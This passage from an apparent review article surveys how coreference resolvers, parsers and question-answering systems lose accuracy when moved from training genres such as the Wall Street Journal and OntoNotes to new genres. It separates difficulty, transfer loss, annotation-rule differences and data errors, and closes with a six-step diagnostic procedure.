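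Moosavi and Strube (2017), in *Lexical Features in Coreference Resolution*, measured how much vocabulary the training and test sets of OntoNotes share. Both sets contain the same seven kinds of text. For each kind, they calculated the share of coreferring names and noun phrases in the test set that also corefer in the training set. It was 76% for the Bible, between 38% and 49% for news, magazines, broadcasts and web pages, and 37% for phone calls. A system can therefore do well on this test partly by remembering names and phrases from the training set.

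To measure how much remembering training text helps, the researchers trained each of several systems twice, once on all genres and once without the test genre. The rule-based Stanford system does no learning, so it has one score per genre. Berkeley and cort are statistical systems that combine words with features such as gender and number, and deep-coref is a neural network that relies mainly on words. The scores are CoNLL F1.

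| System | Bible, in training | Bible, left out | Web pages, in training | Web pages, left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 65.0 | 65.0 | 53.8 | 53.8 |
| Berkeley | 70.7 | 64.2 | 56.1 | 57.3 |
| cort | 72.6 | 64.6 | 59.3 | 58.9 |
| cort without word features | 69.5 | 64.3 | 56.8 | 57.1 |
| deep-coref | 75.6 | 66.1 | 61.5 | 57.2 |

Deep-coref beat the rule-based system by more than ten points on the Bible when its training set included the Bible, but by only one point when it did not. On web pages, where the overlap with the training data is low, leaving the genre out of training lowered deep-coref's score by four points and slightly raised Berkeley's. Cort still lost five points on the Bible after its word features were removed, so words do not fully explain the drop. Moosavi and Strube, who ran this test, suggest that cort had memorised other properties of the expressions it had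 seen.

They also found that deep-coref linked two common-noun phrases with different main words in 49 cases, which seems to require knowledge of meaning. In 44 of these cases, the same pair of main words had occurred in the training set, and the other five links were all wrong.

Deep-coref's lead over the rule-based system also shrank on 30 Wikipedia articles that Ghaddar and Langlais had annotated by the OntoNotes rules. Deep-coref scored 65.6 on OntoNotes and 53.1 on the articles, while the rule-based system scored 55.6 and 51.8. The lead fell from 10 points to 1.3, so years of progress on OntoNotes had hardly improved results on Wikipedia.

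### Parsers, from newspaper to fiction and talk

The longest record of such tests comes from parsing. For decades, nearly every English parser was trained on the *Wall Street Journal* part of the Penn Treebank. Parsers are usually scored by F1 over phrases, where a phrase counts as correct if it covers the same stretch of words and has the same label as a phrase in the reference annotation.

Gildea (2001), in *Corpus Variation and Parser Performance*, trained a parser on the *Journal* and tested it on the Brown corpus, whose parsed sections are mostly fiction. McClosky, Charniak and Johnson (2006), in *Reranking and Self-Training for Parser Adaptation*, reprint the results, which cover sentences of up to 40 words.

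| Trained on | Tested on | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| *Journal* | *Journal* | 86.4 |
| *Journal* | Brown | 80.6 |
| Brown | Brown | 84.0 |
| Both | Brown | 84.3 |

The *Journal* parser lost 5.8 points on Brown. A parser trained on Brown (third row) scored 3.4 points higher there than the *Journal* parser, although the parsed part of Brown has only about half as many sentences. At least 3.4 points of the loss therefore come from unfamiliar text. The other 2.4 come from Brown being harder to parse or from its smaller training set. A cross-genre gap usually mixes these causes, and only a system trained on the new genre can help to separate them.

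McClosky and colleagues later regained most of the loss without any annotated fiction. Their parser, also trained on the *Journal*, scored 89.7 there and 82.9 on Brown. They added a second program that chose among the parser's 50 best guesses, had the combined system parse up to 2.5 million sentences from the *Los Angeles Times*, and retrained the parser on the output. It then scored 87.8 on Brown, compared with 88.4 for a system trained on Brown itself. The extra text was still news, so part of what looked like unfamiliarity with fiction may have been a shortage of data. Phone conversations were much harder for the original parser, which scored 74.0 on them, and both improvements together raised this only to 77.0.

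Neural networks then replaced the older statistical parsers. They have many more adjustable parameters, so they might fit the newspaper they were trained on too closely. Fried, Kitaev and Klein tested this in *Cross-Domain Generalization of Neural Constituency Parsers* (2019) by training both kinds of parser on the *Journal* and running them on fiction, biomedical text and web text.

| Parser | *Journal* | Brown | Biomedical | Web |
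|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLLIP (not neural) | 91.5 | 85.9 | 79.6 | 79.9 |
| In-Order (neural) | 91.5 | 85.6 | 80.3 | 79.1 |
| Chart (neural) | 93.3 | 88.0 | 82.7 | 82.2 |
| In-Order with BERT | 95.7 | 93.5 | 87.8 | 89.3 |

BLLIP and In-Order score the same on news and lose about the same everywhere else, so neural parsers were neither more nor less robust. Adding BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of unannotated text, mainly books and Wikipedia, cut In-Order's errors by 50% on the *Journal*, 55% on Brown, 49% on the web and 38% on biomedical text. Fried and colleagues had expected BERT to help most on unfamiliar text, but it cut errors by similar proportions everywhere. The gap in points between news and other text still shrank, because a similar proportional cut removes more points where there are more errors.

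Gains on unfamiliar text have been slower since then. A BERT-based parser in *Fast Rule-Based Decoding* (2022) scored 95.7 on the *Journal* and averaged 87.2 on five other kinds of text, with 92.1 on law, 87.0 on forum posts, 86.3 on dialogue, 86.3 on literature and 84.3 on reviews. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Learning on LLM Back Generation Treebank for Cross-domain Constituency Parsing*, raised the average to 88.5. They took parse trees of sentences from the new domains, removed about three quarters of the words, had GPT-4 fill the gaps, and trained on the result. When GPT-4 parsed sentences itself, it averaged only 79, even when only its well-formed trees were counted. Between 2022 and 2025, the gap to news narrowed from about eight and a half points to about seven.

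### Coreference on twelve new genres

The loss in coreference is larger. Zhu, Pradhan and Zeldes (2021), in *OntoGUM*, converted the twelve genres that GUM then contained to the OntoNotes rules, so that they could test a system trained on OntoNotes on new genres under nearly the same scheme. They tested the rule-based Stanford system that Moosavi and Strube had used and a neural system from 2019. The neural system is built on SpanBERT, a relative of BERT, and was trained on OntoNotes. It considers every stretch of text up to a set length, keeps those that look most like mentions, and for each one picks an earlier mention as its antecedent, or none.

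The neural system's CoNLL F1 fell from 79.6 on OntoNotes to 64.6 on OntoGUM, and the rule-based system's fell from 57.8 to 39.7. The table gives the scores by genre. Its pronoun shares come from the corpus's mention counts, and its last column shows whether the neural system was told who was speaking or writing.

| Genre | Neural | Rule-based | Pronouns, % of mentions | Speaker labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
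| Vlogs | 73.3 | 52.8 | 68 | Yes |
| Interviews | 68.2 | 34.5* | 47 | Yes |
| Conversation | 68.0 | 44.4 | 71 | Yes |
| Speeches | 67.0 | 45.8 | 41 | Yes |
| Biographies | 66.4 | 44.1 | 34 | No |
| Fiction | 64.8 | 44.0 | 62 | Yes |
| Academic writing | 62.2 | 35.4 | 21 | No |
| Travel guides | 62.1 | 32.7 | 22 | No |
| Reddit posts | 61.7 | 46.8 | 58 | Yes |
| News | 60.6 | 45.3 | 19 | No |
| How-to guides | 57.4 | 29.2 | 49 | No |
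| Textbooks | 55.5 | 32.3 | 35 | No |

*Zhu and colleagues print 27.6 here, but the three measures they give for interviews average 34.5.

The neural system's errors were mostly missed mentions. When it marked an expression as a mention, it was right 89% of the time on OntoNotes and 85% on OntoGUM, but it found 87% of the mentions on OntoNotes and only 69% on OntoGUM. In how-to guides it found 52%, although 93% of the expressions it marked were mentions. Someone using it on how-to guides would see few wrong links and would not notice the many missing ones.

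The rule-based system's drop in performance is more surprising, since its rules are the same for every text. But it relies on other programs, trained mainly on news, to identify parts of speech and names. Even a rule-based system can therefore be affected by the genre its components were trained on.

The neural system's lead almost vanished in Moosavi and Strube's test on Wikipedia, but in this test it led by 22 points on OntoNotes and by 25 on OntoGUM, and it was ahead in all twelve genres. Its score fell sharply on OntoGUM, but the progress since 2017 carried over to new genres.

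The order of the genres is almost the reverse of what Walker's result would lead us to expect. The neural system did best on vlogs, and it scored seven points higher on conversation than on news, the genre that makes up about 30% of OntoNotes. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the system does better on spoken genres partly because they have more pronouns, which are easier to find and link than noun phrases. They add that speaker labels make it easy to resolve "I" and "you", since a vlogger's "I" is nearly always the vlogger.

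These explanations fit the highest and lowest scores better than those in the middle. Reddit posts have both advantages and came ninth, while biographies have neither and came fifth. The rank correlation between the share of pronouns and the neural score is about 0.45, which could easily be chance with twelve genres. The scores for recorded speech also overestimate performance in practice, because the test supplies speaker labels, whereas a program that transcribes a meeting must first work out who is talking.

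The pronouns in Walker's dialogue sample were also all "it", whereas OntoGUM's scores include the easy "I" and "you". OntoGUM still contains the hard kind of pronoun. In one vlog, a radiologist talks about doing ultrasounds all day, then about falling ill on holiday, and then says, "I think they're cough drops." The system grouped the cough drops with the ultrasounds. The radiologist was presumably holding up a packet, much as the client had the pump at hand.

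The OntoGUM genre closest in purpose to Walker's task dialogues is the how-to guide, which was the rule-based system's worst genre and the neural system's second worst. Her finding may therefore hold better for instructions than for conversation in general, though how-to guides are only a rough substitute for task dialogue.

The two systems agree only partly on which genres are hard. Both do best on vlogs and worst on textbooks and how-to guides. But news ranks fourth for the rule-based system and tenth for the neural one, and Reddit ranks second and ninth. The rank correlation between the systems is 0.60 without interviews and 0.48 with the recalculated interview score. Difficulty therefore depends on the system as well as the genre, so one system's scores are a poor guide to where another will fail.

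Both orders are also uncertain. OntoGUM had only five vlogs, five conversations, five speeches and five textbook chapters, so each of those scores comes from at most five documents. Gildea's third row separates harder text from unfamiliar text, but Zhu and colleagues could not do the same because GUM was too small to train a neural system. GUM has since grown by about two thirds, from 151,000 tokens to 250,000 in version 11.

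### Kinds of dialogue

A 2021 competition, the CODI-CRAC shared task, tested coreference on four collections of dialogue: recorded meetings, phone calls, chats in which one person tries to persuade another to give to charity, and conversations between characters in a fantasy game. *Adapted End-to-End Coreference Resolution System for Anaphoric Identities in Dialogues* (Xu and Choi, 2021) describes the winning entry, a neural system of the same type as the one in OntoGUM, trained first on OntoNotes and a similar corpus and then on ARRAU.

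For the final entry, they also trained it on the development sets, which come from the same four collections as the test data. The table gives the scores before and after this step. The last column gives the scores that Anikina, Skachkova and colleagues (2022) report in *Anaphora Resolution in Dialogue* for their own system in the following year's competition.

| Collection | Test dialogues | Turns per dialogue | Winner, before | Winner, after | Anikina and colleagues, 2022 |
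|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 3 | 488 | 55.4 | 64.0 | 51.4 |
| Phone calls | 22 | 91 | 68.2 | 74.5 | 60.6 |
| Persuasion chats | 28 | 20 | 75.4 | 78.4 | 69.9 |
| Fantasy game | 21 | 14 | 77.0 | 80.3 | 72.1 |

Scores on the four dialogue collections differ by up to 16 points after the extra training and 22 before it, which a single score for "dialogue" would not show. The collections' order of difficulty matches the length of their dialogues, given here as turns per dialogue in the 2021 test sets. A pronoun in a meeting has more possible antecedents, and the meetings also have four speakers while the others have two. With four collections and only three meetings, this explanation is no more than plausible. Anikina and colleagues found the same order with a different system, so the difficulty probably lies in the dialogues themselves.

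Extra training on the development set, which included seven meetings, raised the winner's score by almost nine points on meetings and three on the fantasy game. Training on OntoNotes beforehand added eight points on the fantasy game but only half a point on meetings. Training on news, broadcasts and web pages apparently helps a system a lot with short written-style exchanges and very little with meetings.

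The competition scores are not comparable with OntoNotes scores because the competition also gave systems credit for marking expressions mentioned only once. Just allowing the system to mark these raised its score on meetings from 32 to 54.

The main scores also leave out pronouns that refer to whole utterances, which had a separate contest. In one persuasion chat, a person offers ten dollars, and the other replies that the children "will appreciate it", meaning the offer. Li and Ng (2022) found in *End-to-End Neural Discourse Deixis Resolution in Dialogue* that pronouns make up 93% of such references in dialogue and 76% in written text. Unlike a noun phrase such as "the move", the pronoun "it" gives no hint about what it refers to. The best system of 2021 scored between 35 and 52 on these references, depending on the collection and how much help it got. Walker's methods failed on the same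 kind of pronoun in 1989.

### Discourse parsing

Discourse parsing identifies how the statements in a text are related, for example that one gives the cause of another, whereas coreference resolution identifies which expressions refer to the same thing. In Rhetorical Structure Theory, the most common scheme for discourse parsing, annotators divide a text into clause-like units and join neighbouring units into larger pieces until the whole text forms one tree. At each join they mark which piece is more central and how the pieces are related.

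The usual training corpus is again the *Wall Street Journal*. Parsers tested on it agree with human annotators almost as closely as the annotators agree with one another. In *Why Can't Discourse Parsing Generalize?*, Liu and Zeldes (2023) trained one of the best parsers separately on the *Journal* and on GUM, and tested each version on both corpora.

| Trained on | Tested on | Correct joins (F1) | Correct joins with the right central piece (F1) |
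|---|---|---|---|
| *Journal* | *Journal* | 76.5 | 65.9 |
| *Journal* | GUM news | 71.0 | 57.5 |
| *Journal* | GUM, all 12 genres | 65.3 | 49.5 |
| GUM | GUM, all 12 genres | 69.9 | 57.0 |
| GUM | *Journal* | 72.7 | 57.4 |
| Human agreement | *Journal* | 78.7 | 66.8 |

The *Journal* parser lost 11 points on joins and 16 on central pieces when tested on GUM. Training on GUM recovered about five and eight of those points, respectively, so by the reasoning used for Gildea's parser, both unfamiliar text and harder text contributed to the loss. The parser trained on GUM scored no lower on the *Journal* than on GUM, but well below the parser trained on the *Journal*. The *Journal* parser was weakest on the structure of whole documents. It found the most central unit in one of GUM's 24 test documents, while the parser trained on GUM found it in nine.

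Liu and Zeldes kept the annotation rules fixed by training parsers on GUM with one genre removed at a time, and compared the results with those of a parser that had seen every genre. Removing how-to guides lowered the score on joins in that genre from 76.5 to 67.1, the largest loss. Removing news slightly improved the score on news. They removed four smaller genres together, including conversation, and the score on conversation fell from 45.4 to 42.7. How-to guides were hard only for a parser that had not seen any. Conversation was hard in both cases, though GUM then had few conversations to learn from. However, conversation was the third easiest genre for the neural coreference system, so how difficult a genre is depends on the task.

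A parser trained on news can mislabel a clause when a familiar word is used differently in another genre. One of the how-to guides advises against using a joke "until you're completely comfortable with it", where the "until" clause states a condition. In the *Journal*, "until" signals a time in 85% of cases. The parser, which had seen no how-to guides, labelled the clause as background circumstance.

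A last experiment compared training sets of about 5,700 units each, drawn from either three genres or six. Training on six genres, with about half as much text from each, gave scores about one point higher on average on genres that were in neither set. The gain is small but statistically significant, and Liu and Zeldes conclude that adding new genres should take priority over adding more text from existing ones.

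In *Bridging Discourse Treebanks with a Unified Rhetorical Structure Parser* (Chistova, 2025), a parser trained on GUM scored 66.9 on joins in GUM's own test set and 58.0 on GENTLE's unseen genres. Here the parser also had to divide the text into units itself. Another parser, UniRST, was trained on 18 corpora in 11 languages and scored 57.4 on GENTLE. It was a little better than the GUM parser at naming relations, but the additional corpora, four of them English, did not reduce the loss on new genres by much. Chistova also tested each single-corpus parser on all 18 corpora, and the *Journal* parser's score fell from 74.9 to an average of 40.2. Most of that average comes from corpora in other languages and with other annotation rules, so the drop greatly overstates the effect of genre.

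Changing from one kind of dialogue to another causes a similar drop in performance. In *Improving Multi-Party Dialogue Discourse Parsing via Domain Integration* (2021), parsers trained on players' chat in a game did significantly worse on chat about the Ubuntu operating system, and parsers trained on the Ubuntu chat did significantly worse on the game chat.

### Why some losses are small

The smallest loss in these results is the BERT parser's drop from 95.7 to 93.5 on fiction. One likely reason is that genres share most of their grammar. A parser learns rules such as "a noun phrase can consist of an article and a noun". In *Fast Rule-Based Decoding*, between 25% and 35% of the rules in the five new domains never appear in the *Journal* training set, but the rules that do appear there account for over 95.8% of all uses. For names and noun phrases in OntoNotes, by contrast, the overlap with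 the training set was below half in six of the seven genres, even though the training set contained every genre.

Patterns that span more of the sentence carry over less well. *Investigating Non-local Features for Neural Constituency Parsing* (2021) compares how often short sequences of phrase types occur in the *Journal* and in other domains. The correlation is above 0.75 for sequences of three and falls as the sequences get longer. The same holds across tasks. A program trained on the *Journal* to cut text into clause-like units, a local decision, lost five points when tested on GUM. A parser that joins those units into a tree, a decision that can depend on the whole document, lost 11 points.

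BERT's pretraining data probably mattered too. BERT was pretrained on books and Wikipedia, and it helped most on Brown, which is mostly fiction, and least on biomedical text, which is unlike either source. Fried and colleagues suggest this themselves, but they can't establish it with only three English test sets. Their Chinese results also fit this explanation. A Chinese BERT halved the errors on newswire but cut those on broadcast conversation by only a quarter, and the gap between the two genres stayed at 16 points.

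A small loss in F1 can understate the difference a user would notice, because most phrases are short and easy. The BERT parser got every phrase right in 57% of sentences from the *Journal*, 52% from Brown and 44% from the web. It did so in 18% of sentences from biomedical text, although its F1 there was still 87.8.

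## Is it the genre, the annotation or the test sample?

When a system scores lower on a new corpus, the genre is rarely the only thing that has changed. Different people have usually annotated the new texts, often by different rules, and the test set contains different documents and its own annotation errors. Gildea could separate the effect of harder text from that of unfamiliar text because he had also trained a parser on the new corpus. The same comparison works for coreference, where part of the drop in score comes from a change in what counts as a correct answer.

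### Difficulty and transfer loss

Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, wrote Gildea's kind of comparison as a formula. Suppose a system trains on corpus A and its score drops on corpus B. A second copy of the system, trained on B, shows how well the system can do there, so the drop splits in two:

difficulty = (A-trained system on A) − (B-trained system on B)

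transfer loss = (B-trained system on B) − (A-trained system on B)

drop = difficulty + transfer loss

Porada, Olteanu and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment that provides these numbers for coreference in *Challenges to Evaluating the Generalization of Coreference Resolution Models*, and Porada's thesis, *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, develops it further. They trained a neural system called LingMess separately on three corpora: OntoNotes; PreCo, which contains 12.5 million words of text from English exams; and Phrase Detectives, which consists mostly of Wikipedia articles and fiction annotated by players of an online game. The table gives CoNLL F1, and the last two columns are calculated with the formula.

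| Trained on → tested on | Score at home | Score on the new corpus | Score of a system trained there | Difficulty | Transfer loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes → PreCo | 80.9 | 64.5 | 77.1 | 3.8 | 12.6 |
| PreCo → OntoNotes | 77.1 | 55.4 | 80.9 | −3.8 | 25.5 |
| OntoNotes → Phrase Detectives | 80.9 | 70.8 | 44.3 | 36.6 | −26.5 |
| Phrase Detectives → OntoNotes | 44.3 | 43.3 | 80.9 | −36.6 | 37.6 |

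The OntoNotes system dropped 16.4 points on PreCo. PreCo is only 3.8 points harder by this measure, so most of the drop is transfer loss. The transfer loss from PreCo to OntoNotes is twice as large. Averaging the two directions cancels the difference in difficulty, so the average drop and the average transfer loss are both about 19 points.

The last row shows that a small drop does not always mean a system generalises well. The Phrase Detectives system lost only one point on OntoNotes, but it scored poorly on both corpora and was 37.6 points below a system trained on OntoNotes.

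The opposite mistake is to blame a system for a drop in performance that comes from harder text. Calderon and colleagues tested 21 models on seven tasks, including sentiment analysis and summarisation, in more than 14,000 combinations of training and test domains. Many of the large drops occurred because the test domain was harder, and a model trained on that domain did no better. Most of their domains differ in topic, such as reviews of books and of kitchen goods, so transfer losses between genres may be larger than those they found.

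They also gave every domain in a task the same amount of training data, which Porada and colleagues could not do. PreCo's training set has 36,120 documents, while OntoNotes has 2,802. Some of the PreCo system's score of 77.1 probably comes from the extra data. With equal training sets, PreCo would look harder and the transfer loss would look smaller.

### When the definition changes

Some of the 12.6-point transfer loss comes from differences in annotation rules rather than unfamiliar text. One PreCo passage says that melting permafrost can destroy "trees and forests", and that when holes form in the ground, "trees fall into them and die". PreCo's annotators marked the two uses of "trees" as coreferring. A system trained on OntoNotes doesn't link them, which is correct under the OntoNotes rules. Those rules allow links between generic expressions, which refer to a kind of thing in general,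 only in special cases, such as when one of them is a pronoun.

The corpora also differ on sentences of the form "X is Y". In "He is the teacher", PreCo's annotators linked "he" with "the teacher", while the OntoNotes annotators treated "the teacher" as a description. PreCo's rules also allow more links for nouns that modify other nouns, such as "Taiwan" in "Taiwan authorities", and for mentions inside other mentions, such as "himself" in "he himself".

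To find out how much such rules matter, Porada and colleagues compared the gap for each type of expression with the gap for the whole corpus:

aggregate gap = |*f*(*X*) − *f*(*X̂*)|

type gap = |*f*(*Xₜ*) − *f*(*X̂ₜ*)|

Here *f* is a system's score, *X* is the corpus it was trained on, *X̂* is another corpus, and the subscript *t* restricts the score to mentions of one type. They used B-cubed, which scores each mention separately and so can be averaged over any subset. A program identified the types from grammar, for example counting a noun phrase as generic if it began with "a" or "an" or was a plural without an article.

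As written, the formulas keep the system fixed and change the corpus, so they mix differences in corpus difficulty with transfer loss. The gaps published by Porada and colleagues compare two systems on the same test set instead, which removes the effect of difficulty. For PreCo, these gaps are the differences between the last two columns of this table.

| Mentions in PreCo's test set | Number | Trained on OntoNotes | Trained on PreCo |
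|---|---|---|---|
| All | 25,983 | 64.2 | 76.3 |
| Generic | 3,520 | 12.0 | 70.5 |
| Modifying another noun | 2,163 | 5.0 | 77.1 |
| Nested | 1,760 | 11.6 | 55.9 |
| "X is Y" | 1,410 | 0.8 | 63.7 |

The aggregate gap is 12.1 points and the gap for generics is 58.5. The four types make up about a third of all mentions. Weighting each type's gap by its share of mentions gives about 20 points, more than the aggregate gap. This estimate is rough, because F1 scores don't add up this way and one mention can belong to two types. But the differences in definition are large enough to account for most of the transfer loss.

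The same pattern appears in other genres. The OntoNotes system scored 7 on ARRAU's generics and 17 on those in a corpus of television transcripts, while the PreCo system scored 48 and 53. A system's success with generics seems to depend more on the annotation rules of its training data than on the kind of text.

The PreCo system marked 1,158 mentions in "X is Y" sentences in the OntoNotes test set, where the annotators had marked 12. One sentence says that a guest in a studio "is Professor Zhou Hanhug". The system linked the guest with the professor, which is correct under PreCo's rules but an error under those of OntoNotes. Such errors help explain why its precision on OntoNotes was only 49, against a recall of 64.

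Porada and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational. They did not re-annotate PreCo by the OntoNotes rules. PreCo's guidelines are not public, so they worked out its definition of coreference from the published description and the data.

### Holding the rules or the texts fixed

OntoGUM is closer to a controlled experiment because it applies the OntoNotes rules to new genres. A program converted GUM's annotation by removing bridging links, "X is Y" links and most noun modifiers, and by breaking some chains in two (Zhu, Pradhan and Zeldes, 2021, *Anatomy of OntoGUM*). In one story, a woman takes a man "home" to her parents, who live on "a farm several miles outside of town" and never leave "the farm". GUM's annotators put all three expressions in one chain. The OntoNotes rules don't allow a phrase starting with "a" to refer back, so the program started a new chain at "a farm". It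 removed chains with only one expression last, because the earlier steps create more of them.

To check the conversion, three annotators, one of whom had worked on OntoNotes, marked three of the documents from scratch. The converted version scored about 92 against their annotations, which is about as high as agreement between OntoNotes annotators. After discussing the differences, they attributed only 8 errors in 371 mentions to the conversion. Differences in how coreference is defined therefore explain little of the neural system's 15-point loss on OntoGUM, although the check covers only 2,500 tokens.

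Corpora that follow the same written rules can still apply them differently. OntoNotes annotators marked 247 nested mentions in the test set that Porada and colleagues used, while OntoGUM's test set has two. When a text mentions "the bed itself", systems trained on OntoNotes link "itself" to the bed. The conversion that produced OntoGUM removed such links, so its scorer counts the systems' links as errors.

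The reverse experiment keeps the texts and changes the annotation. Dredze, Blitzer and colleagues gave an early reason to try it in *Frustratingly Hard Domain Adaptation for Dependency Parsing* (2007), where they suspected that differing guidelines were a main source of parsers' errors on new domains. *Are UD Treebanks Getting More Consistent?* (2023) follows two English corpora, GUM and a collection of web texts, through several releases in which their maintainers corrected the grammatical annotation. A parser trained on the same GUM documents each time got 81.8% of the words in the web corpus right with the older annotation and 84.3% with the newer one. A parser trained on the web corpus itself improved only from 90.2% to 90.9%. The gap between the two parsers fell from 8.5 points to 6.6, so inconsistent annotation had caused at least part of it.

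Two French corpora are close to a natural version of this experiment. LitBankFr consists mainly of excerpts from novels that are also in a corpus called Democrat, but LitBankFr's annotators marked only certain categories, such as people, places and vehicles. According to Novák and colleagues, LitBankFr has 7 entities per thousand words that are mentioned more than once, and Democrat has 25. Democrat also contains other texts, which may explain some of the difference. Even so, a system trained on Democrat would probably lose points on LitBankFr for marking things that Democrat's annotators had marked in the same novels.

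### Errors in the data

A software error can be mistaken for a hard genre, and the Latin corpus CorefLat is an extreme case. A competition's baseline system scored 6.8 on it, then 37 once the organisers had corrected their conversion software. The low score had seemed plausible because the texts span several centuries and include Caesar's account of the Gallic War, Augustine's *Confessions* and two plays. The original annotators had recorded some coreference as links between pairs of mentions and some as groups of mentions, but the software read only the links.

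Testing a second system would not have exposed the problem. In *Closing the Gap at CRAC 2026*, Bourgois, Seminck and Poibeau (2026) built their system on a language model with a quite different design from the baseline's, and an early version scored 4.9 on CorefLat's development set. Both systems had learned from the same incomplete annotation and were scored against it.

The most frequently mentioned person or thing in any CorefLat document had only 14 mentions. In a corpus of German newspaper commentaries, whose documents are less than an eighth as long on average, the highest count was 15. Comparing these corpus statistics takes a few minutes and would have given good reason to inspect the Latin files.

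Phrase Detectives is a stranger case, and the formula is misleading here. On the Phrase Detectives test set, the system trained on that corpus scored 44.3 and the system trained on OntoNotes scored 70.8. By the formula, Phrase Detectives is therefore 36.6 points harder than OntoNotes, and the OntoNotes system has a negative transfer loss. But the OntoNotes system did better on Phrase Detectives than on any of the other five new corpora, so the texts are not especially hard. The Phrase Detectives system had the lowest score on all seven test sets, which points to a problem with its training.

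Neither the thesis chapter nor the earlier article explains the result, but the corpus builders' own paper, *Aggregating Crowdsourced and Automatic Judgments to Scale Up a Corpus* (Yu, Paun and colleagues, 2022), suggests a cause. A statistical model combined players' answers to produce the training labels. Players had finished only about 70% of the documents, so a coreference program supplied additional answers for the rest. Experts annotated the test documents, using a fuller set of rules. Software also picked out the expressions to be labelled, less accurately than people would have.

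The system may therefore have learned from noisy labels and then been tested on cleaner ones. By the CoNLL average, it found only 34% of the links that annotators had marked in OntoNotes, and 61% of the links it proposed were correct. One would expect this pattern if many links were missing from its training data. The builders trained a different system on the corpus, and it scored 56.1 on another set of 20 expert-annotated documents, which is better but still low. Nobody has tested the explanation directly, for example by having experts re-annotate part of the training set, so 44.3 is not yet a usable estimate of how difficult the texts are.

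### New texts, the same procedure and a human control

Building new test sets by exactly the procedure that produced the old one isolates the effect of the text more cleanly. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) did this for SQuAD in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*. In SQuAD, a system reads a Wikipedia paragraph and answers a question with words taken from that paragraph. The score is again an F1, which here measures the overlap between the system's words and those that people chose.

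They collected paragraphs from 48 new Wikipedia articles, the *New York Times*, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products, and matched their lengths to those of the original paragraphs. Online workers then wrote and answered questions under almost the same instructions, time limits and pay as the original workers. The researchers ran over 100 existing SQuAD systems on the new questions. They also answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves, after practising on 500 others. The table gives the points lost relative to the original test set, on which the researchers scored 95.1.

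| | New Wikipedia | *New York Times* | Reddit | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All systems, average | 1.5 | 3.8 | 14.0 | 17.4 |
| BERT-Large | 1.9 | 2.1 | 11.5 | 11.9 |
| People | 2.7 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 3.0 |

Miller and colleagues split a system's drop into the parts caused by years of tuning systems to the old test set, by the change of text, and by chance in drawing the new sample. The new Wikipedia set has the same kind of text as the old one, so its 1.5-point drop reflects tuning and chance, along with any small differences in how the workers annotated it. Subtracting 1.5 points from the drops on Reddit and Amazon leaves about 12.5 and 16 points that come from the change of text.

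The small drop on Wikipedia also suggests that repeated use of the test set did not inflate scores much. If it had, the highest-scoring systems would have lost much more than the others on the new questions, and they did not. The comparison did reveal three systems that scored much higher on the development set than on the test set. Their developers had trained them on the development set.

Judging by the human scores, the new texts were not much harder to answer questions about. People lost about three points on Reddit and Amazon, but they lost nearly as much on the new Wikipedia articles, so hardly any of their loss can be due to the genre. The systems' extra loss of 12 to 16 points is therefore mostly a weakness of the systems.

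Unlike Calderon and colleagues' comparison system, this control needs no training data from the new genre, but it can't show whether a system scored lower because the text was unfamiliar. A system trained on Amazon reviews could have shown this. If it had scored 92 on them, the loss would have come from unfamiliar text, whereas a score of 75 would have meant that systems of that time couldn't match people on reviews, however much they trained on them. Miller and colleagues had no large training sets for the new texts, so they couldn't tell which was the case. They did test systems trained on six question-answering datasets at once. The best of these beat every SQuAD-only system on Reddit and Amazon, though many of the others gained little.

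Without this control over how the questions were written, the results would have been hard to interpret. People score about 10 points lower on NewsQA, another question-answering test, than on SQuAD, so a system's 10-point drop between the two might have nothing to do with the change from encyclopedia to news.

XLNet, the top system on the original test, lost nearly 10 points of F1 on the *New York Times* questions, and about 40 points when only exactly matching answers counted. Most of the lost answers must have been nearly right, which suggests a problem with details such as punctuation. Miller and colleagues converted the newspaper's special characters to plain ones, but the drop remained, and it is still unexplained. A close variant of XLNet did not have this problem.

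### A different mix of cases

A genre can also lower a score by containing more hard cases. Miller and colleagues sorted samples of the questions by the kind of reasoning they required. Matching the question's wording to the passage required outside knowledge in 8% of the original questions, compared with 20% on Reddit and 19% on Amazon. They then recalculated the original scores as if the old test had the same mix of questions as the new ones. The change in mix explained almost none of the drop, and differences in answer type or sentence structure explained little.

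*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) generalizes this kind of calculation. It compares two populations on the inputs they share, which separates a change in the inputs from a change in how the inputs relate to the correct answers. The same kind of calculation, comparing only the pronoun "it" across Walker's samples, cut the drop for Hobbs's method from about 25 points to 10. The remaining 10 points include whatever makes "it" harder in the dialogues and any difference in how Walker judged the correct answers in the two kinds of text.

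### Deciding which cause is at work

The order of the checks matters, because an error in the data makes every later comparison meaningless.

1. **Inspect the data.** Compare the number and length of coreference chains with those of similar corpora, and read some of the system's errors. Have people re-annotate a few documents by the written rules and score the corpus against their version. A corpus that gets 60 on this check can't support a claim about genre.
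2. **Test new texts of the old genre**, collected and annotated in the same way. A drop on these comes from tuning, chance or the collection procedure.
3. **Ask people to do the task** on the old and new test sets, under the same scoring rules. If they lose as much as the system does, the new set is harder or its labels are less consistent.
4. **Train a comparison system on the new corpus**, with the same amount of data, and calculate difficulty and transfer loss in both directions. If the comparison system scores below one trained elsewhere, go back to the first step.
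5. **List the differences between the annotation rules** and score each affected type separately. Where possible, convert one corpus to the rules of the other and repeat the fourth step.
6. **Compare like with like**, such as "it" with "it", to find out how much of the remaining loss comes from the mix of cases.

For OntoNotes and PreCo, the fourth step gives 3.8 points of difficulty and 12.6 points of transfer loss. The fifth step attributes much of that loss to definitions, but nobody has done the conversion that would give an exact figure.

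Even after all six steps, some causes cannot be separated. A comparison system learns the new genre's vocabulary and its annotators' habits at the same time, so the transfer loss always includes both. Similarly, Bourgois and colleagues trained their system on all the competition's corpora together, then further on each corpus separately to teach it that corpus's rules. Any improvement from the further training could also have come from practice with that corpus's genre.

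Scoring only the types that both sets of rules treat alike doesn't fully solve the problem. Porada and colleagues point out that the boundaries between types are not always clear. A system that misses one generic mention of "trees" can also lose credit for the other mentions in the same group, including those that both sets of rules accept.

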